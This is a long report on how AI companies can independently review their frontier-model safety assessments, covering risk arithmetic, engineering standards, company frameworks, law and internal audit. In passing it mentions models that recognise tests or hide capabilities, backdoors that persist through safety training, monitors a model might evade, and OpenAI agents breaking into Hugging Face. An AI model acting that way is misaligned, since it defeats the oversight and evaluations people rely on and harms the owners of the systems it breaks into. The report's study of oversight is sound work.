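0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.0005 = 0.000595

or about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the stated risk, and 84% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

This affects how the company should spend its next month of work. If a review halved the chance of a flaw to 2.5%, the total risk would fall to about 3.5 in 10,000. If the team instead halved its stated risk to 1 in 20,000, the total would fall only to about 5.5 in 10,000, and even a stated risk of zero would leave 5 in 10,000.

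Allowing for the chance that an assessment is flawed matters most when the stated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues consider a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. If the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if it were, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same allowance would barely change a stated risk of 10%.

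The formula can also help to rank assessments. Suppose a review would halve the chance of a flaw, and the company would fix whatever the reviewers found. The expected harm the review removes is then half the chance of a flaw, times the extra risk a flaw brings, times the size of the harm. The figures below are invented, with harm measured on a scale where a serious product failure counts as 1.

| Decision | Stated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Size of harm | Expected harm removed |
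|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New feature in a consumer product | 1% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.001 |
| Internal use of a new model | 0.01% | 5% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.25 |
| Release of downloadable weights | 0.01% | 20% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.99 |

The consumer feature has by far the highest stated risk but gains least from a review, so a manager who prioritised reviews by stated risk would get the order backwards. Reversibility affects the size of the harm, because a mistake that nobody can undo keeps doing damage.

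### Where the numbers come from

Nobody can measure the chance that a particular argument is flawed, so Ord and colleagues used error rates from other work as rough substitutes. One study of a large biomedical database found that journals retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. This estimate is still a lower limit, because many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make dosing errors roughly 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on correct doses.

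Long arguments are more likely to be flawed. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis took around 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish.

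The collider's safety case had a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be alive to notice if they had. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The same seems to have happened with Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR accepted its conclusion because of evidence that emerged later, including METR's own tests.

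The risk given a flaw is even harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that for the Large Hadron Collider, a more powerful machine near Geneva, "we really have very little idea" what value to use. In the example above, lowering this figure from 1% to 0.1% reduces the total to about 1.5 in 10,000, while raising it to 10% increases the total to about 51 in 10,000. A company shouldn't publish such a total as a measurement, but it can use the formula to compare assessments if it guesses in the same way for each.

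An undetected flaw in a middling risk estimate could just as well mean that the team had overstated the risk as understated it, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to be too high. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme example of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning is vastly larger than that, so a reviewer should treat such a low figure as a reason to look harder.

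Another worry is that anyone could demand a review by imagining a big enough catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the Challenger launch, calls this problem by its usual name, "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. A company can apply the same test by asking for a plausible route to the harm before it assigns a reviewer. The inputs are soft, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers routinely have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

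### What makes AI assessments uncertain

Many AI safety assessments argue that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. Such arguments get weaker as models improve. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper limit on the model's capabilities. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved before, and METR could not set the limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it needed background trends and information from Anthropic to reach that judgement.

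Failing a test is also weaker evidence that a model lacks a capability than passing is that it has one, because someone may later get more out of the same model with better tools or prompts. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of capability tests as a lower limit on what a model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out one of its thresholds for automated research, and that the assessments it needed were "more subjective than we would like". By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

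Test results are even less reliable when models can recognise tests. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test may behave differently in ordinary use, and one that hides an ability will appear to lack it. In the misalignment section of its August report, Anthropic's first main claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that those capabilities are stronger than it believes and that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. If the models do recognise tests more often, strong covert capabilities would be harder to detect.

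Some evidence is opinion, such as the answers to the survey of 16 Anthropic staff that METR criticised, but outside assessors use similar evidence. For its assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR relied on answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of an Anthropic research team and 212 benchmark scores that the company provided. An outside assessment therefore may not rest on independent evidence.

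More access helps less when the evidence is ambiguous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about what it showed overall.

The choice of what to review should also depend on how an assessment's claims are connected. Anthropic's misalignment case has eight main claims. If each had an independent 5% chance of containing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one flaw would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. This overstates the danger where one claim backs up another. For example, Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that its safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Both claims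 would have to fail for the harm to occur. But if both depend on tests that the model can recognise, they may fail together. Managers should therefore look for assumptions that support several claims when choosing what to review.

### Matching the reviewer's independence to the risk

Engineers who build safety systems have rules for this sort of triage. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as those that shut down a chemical plant. The minimum independence it requires of a system's assessor depends on what could happen if the system failed.

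| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Another person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Another person or another department |
| Several deaths | Another department or another organisation |
| Very many deaths | Another organisation |

In the two middle rows, the choice depends on uncertainty. The stricter option is appropriate when the company has little experience with similar designs, or when the design or technology is unusually complex or new. The standard grades hardware and software in the same way, but uses four "safety integrity levels" in place of the consequences. A frontier AI model that might contribute to many deaths would belong in the bottom row. If a model belonged in one of the middle rows instead, its novelty would favour the stricter option.

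ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has three main grades of reviewer independence. The lowest requires only that the reviewer be someone other than the author. The middle grade requires a reviewer from outside the team who has a different direct superior. The highest requires a reviewer who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. Even this reviewer can work for the same company, so their independence depends heavily on the carmaker's reporting lines.

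Carmakers put each hazard into a class from A to D, based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. The standard requires the highest grade of independence for the overall safety assessment only in class D, but it requires that grade for a review of the hazard analysis whatever class the analysis produces. A team that wrongly puts its product in class A must therefore still have the classification independently checked.

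AI companies could copy this at modest expense by having someone outside the assessing team check every decision *not* to seek an independent review. Copying the classes would be harder, because engineers can usually list the ways a brake controller might fail, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose AI model.

### When AI companies require outside review

Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the report's public version is "significantly redacted".

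A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and Anthropic could plausibly attribute the doubling to automation. A report is significantly redacted if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the official responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors) can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

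These conditions leave large exemptions. No matter how much of the report Anthropic removes, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon does not trigger a compulsory review unless it also crosses the research threshold. A model that has crossed the threshold is exempt if the public report is nearly complete, presumably because readers can check such a report themselves. But they can check only the argument, since they can't run new tests on an unreleased model.

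The first condition also fits poorly with uncertainty, because it applies only once Anthropic *concludes* that a model has crossed the threshold. If nobody can tell whether it has, Anthropic has no duty to bring in a reviewer, although that is when one would be most useful. This could easily happen, because METR and Anthropic already disagree about whether the company's mid-July models might have crossed an early-warning threshold. OpenAI has been more cautious when deciding on safeguards, sometimes treating a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. Anthropic could apply the same principle to outside review.

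Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires by having METR review two sections of the August report. Since April 2026, the policy has also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review, whether or not either condition is met. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and he would like it to do so at least next time. Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its procedures, but that review does not assess whether the safety conclusions are right. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as the latest on 2 December.

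OpenAI has no fixed trigger for independent review. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", for example when a model approaches a new tier of risk. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety policy, provides for third-party testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available. The regular check is internal. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and advises the leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, after concluding that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability.

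The *Frontier Governance Framework* also has exemptions. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update the safety report on each of its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is about as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The last exemption saves work on a report that will soon be out of date. But when a company releases models quickly, this exemption could leave people using a model whose safety report no longer describes it.

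Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without new safeguards. Under version 3.0, from September 2025, when a model reaches a relevant level, Google reviews the safety case before releasing the model. The framework does not require anyone outside the company to take part in the review.

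Most companies could use their existing capability thresholds to trigger independent review. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them. These companies could require an independent reviewer to examine the assessment whenever a model reaches a threshold, or whenever they can't show that it hasn't.

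Companies also made a looser promise, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic signed the accord in 2026. OpenAI says its pilot with four outside organisations meets its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to making outside evaluation the default. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. For each of these risks, both the company's own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model.

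A signatory can skip outside evaluation in two main cases. The first is when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The second is when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is well designed, since a company that can't find a reviewer can't assume a favourable review. The first needs more care, because NASA also judged each new sign of damage against damage it had already accepted.

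California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they use third parties to assess such risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a company could comply by disclosing that it had used none, but customers, journalists and regulators would be able to see that.

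*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so California trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain powers to verify what they say. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report defends this approach as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules, but says California will need to strengthen the organisations that do evaluations.

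Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. The AI policy publication Transformer described three proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest trigger, since a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies, so outside scrutiny would no longer depend on a company deciding that an assessment needed it.

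## Placing a review team inside the organisation

Once a company knows which assessments need independent review, it has to decide who will review them and whom the reviewers will report to. It has good reasons to keep much of this work in-house. Employees can see trade secrets and dangerous test results that the company would hesitate to send outside, and they are available all year. Internal reviewers can be structurally independent of the team that did the assessment, but not of the company.

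### Four internal options

Companies place internal reviewers in four main ways. Details vary, so the table gives a typical version of each.

| Option | Who appoints, pays, promotes and can dismiss the reviewers | What they can see | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second technical team | A research or engineering executive, preferably not the one in charge of the assessing team | Models, code, logs and raw results | Advises |
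| Safety committee | The chief executive picks the members, who keep their ordinary jobs and managers | The assessing team's reports, plus anything else the committee asks for | Advises executives |
| Risk officer | The chief executive, sometimes with the board's consent | Most of the company's safety work | Advises, or approves and blocks |
| Internal audit | The board appoints and can dismiss the head of audit and approves the budget; the head hires and promotes the staff | In principle, everything | Reports to the board, which can block |

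A second technical team can repeat the tests or run new ones to look for flaws in the safety argument. Without such help, a committee or an auditor is unlikely to find a bug in the test software. The team's usual weakness is its reporting line. If both teams report to the same head of research, and that person has promised a release date, the second team has much the same reasons as the first to reach a favourable conclusion.

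A safety committee is cheap and brings together people from research, security, law and policy, who will worry about different things. But its members have other jobs, and they mostly read what the assessing team sends them.

A risk officer works on risk full time and gives the company one named person to hold responsible, which helps when a concern would otherwise go from meeting to meeting unresolved. The officer's independence depends heavily on whether the chief executive can dismiss them without anyone else's approval.

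Internal audit is the only one of the four whose normal reporting line bypasses the chief executive. Auditors mostly check whether the company's risk management works and leave others to judge whether a particular model is safe. They also tend to be slower than a technical team and to know less about AI.

### The three-lines model

Many large companies, especially banks, divide responsibility for managing and checking risk according to the Three Lines Model, published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) applies the model to AI companies. The first line makes the product and is responsible for its risks. The second line gives expert help with those risks and monitors and challenges the first line. The third line, internal audit, checks how well the whole arrangement works and reports to the board.

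In an AI company, the developers and usually the assessing team belong to the first line. The second line includes a safety committee and a technical team that challenges the assessment, provided that team doesn't report to the developers' managers. A risk officer should also be in the second line, but one who approves releases is doing part of the first line's job and later has their own decision to defend.

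The risk officer gives the board estimates of risk, and the head of audit tells it how reliable those estimates are. For example, the officer might report that a model is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon, and the head of audit might add that this estimate depends on a test the model can probably recognise. Boards need both reports because most directors work part-time and know only what executives choose to tell them. Schuett calls this a principal–agent problem because the board is legally responsible for overseeing risk but the executives have the information.

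The three-lines model can make an organisation overconfident. Suppose each line misses 20% of serious flaws. If their misses were independent, all three would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. But if the committee and the auditors both rely on the assessing team's measurements, all three lines will probably miss an error in those measurements. At least one of the later lines needs to be able to take its own measurements.

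### NASA's technical authority

NASA changed its internal review after losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The board that investigated the accident found that the shuttle programme controlled much of the funding for the people who were supposed to check it. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

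NASA first gave authority over technical requirements to its chief engineer, who delegated it to named engineers in particular specialities. In 2006 it switched to a system run through its field centres. A programme or project manager controls the budget and schedule, while engineers in a separate chain of command, which runs up through the centre to the chief engineer, hold the technical authority. NASA has similar chains for safety and for crew health.

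Under this system, the centre's engineering leaders choose the engineer who serves as a project's technical authority. The money for the post comes from outside the project's budget, so the project manager can't save money by cutting the post after an awkward objection. The engineer can attend the project's meetings and see its data every day. The manager needs the engineer's agreement to depart from a technical requirement or accept an additional safety risk.

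An AI company could copy this fairly directly. It would pay a model's reviewers from a central budget, and someone other than the head of the model's development would decide their promotions. The reviewers would also control the thresholds, so that developers could not redefine one after a model had reached it.

Separate funding protects a reviewer who objects, but it helps less when the reviewer has come to see the damage as normal, as many engineers had before the Challenger accident. The same could happen to a technical authority who attends every project meeting, so NASA's design still needs someone who is new to the evidence.

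### How SUBSAFE divides authority

The US Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme after the submarine Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. SUBSAFE covers only what a submarine needs to keep the sea out and to recover if water gets in. It divides authority over those things among three offices:

1. The programme manager is responsible for building or maintaining the submarine on time and within budget, and can choose only among technically acceptable options.
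2. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides which options are acceptable. It does not run the budget or the schedule.
3. The safety and quality office checks, largely through audits, that the work met the requirements and that the records prove it.

NASA's system separates the manager from the engineer who owns the requirements. SUBSAFE adds a separate office to check compliance, so the technical authority, which sets the requirements, doesn't also have to judge how well people followed them. The checkers ask for "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that someone else can verify from measurements, tests or observations, so an experienced engineer's confidence in a weld would not be enough.

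The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes in the half-century before SUBSAFE. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarine design and training improved over the same period, so the improvement isn't all due to SUBSAFE, but this is an unusually good record for such a dangerous activity.

An AI company could copy the division of authority more easily than the standard of evidence. Engineers know what pressure a hull must withstand and can test a pipe joint against it, but nobody has an equivalent limit for a model's inclination to deceive its developers. A survey of 16 employees, such as the one Anthropic used for its February 2026 report, would not count as objective quality evidence of a model's abilities. A compliance office could still check simpler things, such as whether the team ran every planned test and reported both good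 and bad results.

### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use mathematical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a flawed model can cost a bank a great deal before anyone notices. In 2011 two American bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued joint guidance on this risk, known as SR 11-7. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Regulators revise such guidance, so banks need to check the current rules. The 2011 guidance was not written to govern AI companies, and is useful to them mainly as a specification for a reviewer's job.

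The regulators wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives when they are separate from the developers and their own pay rewards finding problems. They need enough technical skill to understand the model. They also need influence, which comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers.

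Reviewers need expertise, willingness to object and influence, and they are much less useful if they lack any one of these. Carmen Segarra, the examiner whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs, had the expertise and was willing to object, but lacked the influence to get her finding upheld. Boeing's authorised representatives knew the aircraft well but worked for the company that wanted it approved. An AI company could check a proposed review team for all three by asking what happens to the reviewers' pay if they find a serious flaw, whether they could reproduce the key result, and what has changed because of their past objections.

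The 2011 guidance lets developers do some of the validation themselves, as long as someone independent critically reviews it. This saves scarce expertise, but it works only if the reviewer knows enough to tell when the developers have skipped a difficult test.

### Anthropic's internal reviewers

Anthropic has a second technical team of the kind in the table, Alignment Stress-Testing, which it created in 2024. According to Schuett, the team's explicit mandate is to show through experiments how the company's alignment strategies could fail. In an early project, its researchers trained models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In 2025 the team reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which METR reviewed from outside.

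The team's formal position is less clear. Anthropic doesn't mention it in the governance rules of its Responsible Scaling Policy or in the procedure for approving risk reports, so the team has no published right to see a draft or delay an approval, whatever influence it has in practice.

The official with formal power at Anthropic is the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post that has existed since the first version of the company's policy in 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's experts draft each risk report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. Afterwards they send the decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

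Sending the criticism with the report is a good rule, because at NASA in 1986 the officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objections. But Anthropic's directors normally receive the report and criticism only after the executives have decided. The board and the Trust must approve a report in advance only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

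The Responsible Scaling Officer also does several jobs that SUBSAFE keeps separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy and interprets it, as a technical authority would, but also approves releases and handles reports that staff have broken the policy. As some protection, Anthropic lets staff report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and requires complaints about the officer to go to at least one board member. It also promises to show unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, who might notice flaws. The published rules don't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them, although that largely determines how independent the officer can be.

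### OpenAI's committees

At OpenAI, review centres on a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI is now rewriting, the group receives two reports before a significant release. The Capabilities Report gives the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

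The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and recommend better ones. It can also ask for outside expert opinion and for what OpenAI calls "deep dives", such as attacks on the model by human experts. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the group decides. Otherwise, a team could avoid review by deciding that its model didn't need any.

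The group can't block a release, because OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept its recommendations. It is also supposed to keep those recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is reasonable advice for choosing between two equally good safeguards, but it could discourage members from recommending a delay when the evidence is thin.

When OpenAI introduced its review group in 2023, the chief executive appointed the members for one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. If that is still the rule, a member who objects too often may not be reappointed. Having the board appoint members for longer fixed terms would be an easy improvement.

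OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the company's board, so it sits above the executives. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, and it oversees major model releases, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). It can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* reports that the committee and the board reviewed the safety assessment of o1, one of the company's early reasoning models, and would receive regular reports on later ones.

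This gives OpenAI clearer board oversight than most of its competitors have. But the committee still relies on reports from inside the company, and OpenAI's framework doesn't give the committee its own auditors to check them.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

An earlier version (2.0) of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework gave three examples of bodies that would approve the company's response when a model reached a dangerous level of capability: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was carrying out the framework.

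Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's safety framework (April 2026) requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before a public release, but doesn't specify which body that is. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, finds it unclear which body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The company's councils may still be doing their jobs, but outsiders can't tell who sits on them or what happens when they reject a release.

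Meta identifies its decision-makers more clearly, but the reporting line of its Director of Alignment and Risk is a problem. The director carries out risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer, who approves releases. A director who finds a serious problem therefore has to report it to the executive whose release it would delay. Meta also has an internal governance function that periodically reviews its risk management, and its board oversees compliance.

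### How the published frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median overall score was 18%. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit.

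| What the company has committed to | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 75% (Anthropic) |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 25% | 50% | 10% or less | 50% (OpenAI, G42, Nvidia) |
| Internal audit of AI risk | 25% | 0% | 10% | 50% (Microsoft) |
| Board committee on risk | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) |

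No company does well on every criterion, but most of the individual practices are already in place at one company or another. A company that copied the best existing commitment on each governance criterion would score 75% for governance, while the median company scores 20%. Doing the same for risk analysis and evaluation would yield only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some of the methods for analysing AI risk still have to be invented.

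G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, shows what is already possible. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for its management risk committee, which brings together the company's top lawyer, its head of technology risk and the two people who lead its work on responsible AI. Judging by their titles, none of the four is mainly responsible for shipping models.

The scores measure what companies have promised in public, not what they do. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is active, but Anthropic scored only 25% for challenging management because its framework did not describe a standing group with that job. A listed company such as Meta may have internal auditors whom it doesn't mention in its AI framework, although the public then has no reason to believe they look at AI risk. The criteria are also adapted from an earlier proposal co-written by three of the scorers,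 so a company with a different but equally good system might lose marks.

The Future of Life Institute published its rating in July 2026, using evidence up to 3 June, so the rating covers Anthropic's policy after its major rewrite in February. A panel of seven experts gave grades instead of percentages. For safety frameworks as a whole, Anthropic received a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C−. The institute found no audit function, internal or external, in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's framework provided for external audits of security only.

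The two ratings use different scales and measure different things, so comparing them can't show whether governance improved. But both showed that the companies had done little about audit. The institute also recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leadership override the Safety Advisory Group.

### The case for internal audit

Schuett gives three main reasons for an AI company to have internal auditors.

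Auditors inside the organisation could find weak practices that nobody else is looking for. Developers may fail to test for a dangerous ability, or play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. A company that has promised to pause if its safeguards are inadequate also has a strong incentive to decide that they are adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether people are applying the policy or only meeting its formal requirements.

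Auditors would also give the board a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Directors reportedly believed that he had withheld important information from them. After staff and the public objected, Altman returned and most of the directors left. Schuett doesn't claim that auditors would have prevented this, but directors with their own information might have been able to establish what was true before deciding whether to dismiss anyone.

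Auditors could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may not want to tell a manager who is determined to release it. Going to a journalist or a regulator could expose sensitive information. An auditor can take the concern to the board without the information leaving the company.

In other industries, researchers have found that companies with internal audit tend to have stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These findings are mostly correlations, and well-run companies may be more likely to set up good audit departments. Fraud is also easier to define than an unsafe model. Schuett wrote that no frontier AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function, so there was no direct evidence from AI companies.

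Schuett accepts that audit adds work and can delay decisions. Senior managers can also capture it informally, for example by making clear which findings they would prefer not to see. To counter capture, Schuett proposes also using outside reviewers. The audit committee could also meet the head of audit regularly without executives present.

### Designing an internal audit function

Gomez and colleagues address the practical questions that Schuett left open, beginning with what auditors should examine. Auditors can audit the model (whether the tests for dangerous abilities measure what they should), the systems around it (whether the company would notice if someone tried to steal it) or the governance (whether the right people decided, with the right information).

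Audits of models give the most direct evidence about danger, but they are expensive and their findings go out of date quickly because people keep finding new ways to attack models. Audits of governance are cheaper and stay relevant for longer, but they can miss technical failures. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures. An auditor who read only the procedures might have been satisfied, even though Equifax had failed to patch a known software vulnerability that attackers then used.

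A company can use its own employees as auditors or hire an outside firm. An in-house team gets to know the company and keeps secrets inside it, but outsiders may doubt that it is impartial. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to sensitive data and may hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an employee runs the audit function and hires outside specialists for particular jobs. The company can then show its most sensitive material only to its own auditors.

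An organisation can outsource its reviews at first and bring them in-house later. Monzo, a British online bank, fully outsourced its audit function in 2018, then used a mixture of external and in-house staff, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A young AI company could do the same instead of waiting to start reviews until it can recruit a full team.

Deciding when to audit is harder. Companies in other industries usually audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a company would release about three between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for governance and other things that change slowly, and more frequent ones for a few high-risk areas. After an incident or an unexpected jump in capability, auditors could do a limited review in six to eight weeks, which would fit between two releases.

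The last choice is what auditors may see. Policies and organisation charts show how the company is supposed to work. Interviews and incident records give a better idea than internal reports of what people actually did. Only technical evidence, such as logs, code and raw test results, lets an auditor check whether a safeguard works, but this evidence is also the most attractive to thieves. A company that withholds it for security reasons should tell its board which conclusions the auditors could not check.

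Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must assign someone to assure the board that the company manages its largest risks adequately, and a head of internal audit is one suggested candidate. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code lets companies choose how to staff and organise this work.

### When the experts are on the team under review

The most serious practical objection to internal review is that the people who best understand a frontier model are usually the ones who built or tested it. If a company moves them into the review team, they may be checking their own work. If it hires professional auditors instead, the assessing team can explain away anything the auditors find. The New York Fed's examiners were in a similar position when they relied on David Beim to explain swaps.

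Schuett agrees that few people know both AI and auditing. He proposes training some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and putting them on the same team. He adds that AI tools could make auditors more capable. Such tools could, for example, search thousands of pages of test records for results that the assessment left out. But if the tool is the model under review, or a closely related model, it may miss the same problems as the assessment or have an incentive to hide them.

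Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period, during which a former member of a technical team can't audit controls they recently helped design. The length is hard to choose because after a year away, an expert would be about three major releases behind. A company could instead move people between product lines, so that someone who had worked on one model's safeguards could immediately review tests of another model's safeguards. This would keep their technical knowledge current but wouldn't distance them from former colleagues.

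The objection is also weaker for some kinds of review. An auditor with access to the documents can find out that the team moved a threshold after seeing the result, dropped a planned test or softened an objection between drafts, without understanding how the model works. Those were among the most useful warning signs in the earlier cases.

A company needs a second technical team when the assessment depends on a new scientific argument, such as a claim that a model could not hide its intentions from the company's monitoring, because someone has to understand the monitoring well enough to try to defeat it. This team should have a separate budget and separate promotions, as NASA's technical authorities do. The auditors can then leave the science to that team, and check that it got the evidence it asked for and that its objections reached the board in the team's own words.

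## Bringing in outside reviewers and setting their terms

Outside reviewers must agree terms with the company before they see anything, even though they don't answer to its chief executive. The terms cover who picks the reviewers, who pays them, what they may see, whom they may talk to, what they may publish, how long they stay and how the arrangement ends. One restrictive term can make the review nearly worthless, even if the company is generous on most of the others.

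In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. The arrangements that followed differ on nearly every term.

| Term | Anthropic with METR (from October) | OpenAI with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (from November) |
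|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Payment | METR takes no money from AI companies | Transluce is unpaid; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, tests and records, different for each assessor |
| Conversations | Directly with employees | For Apollo, freely with approved employees only |
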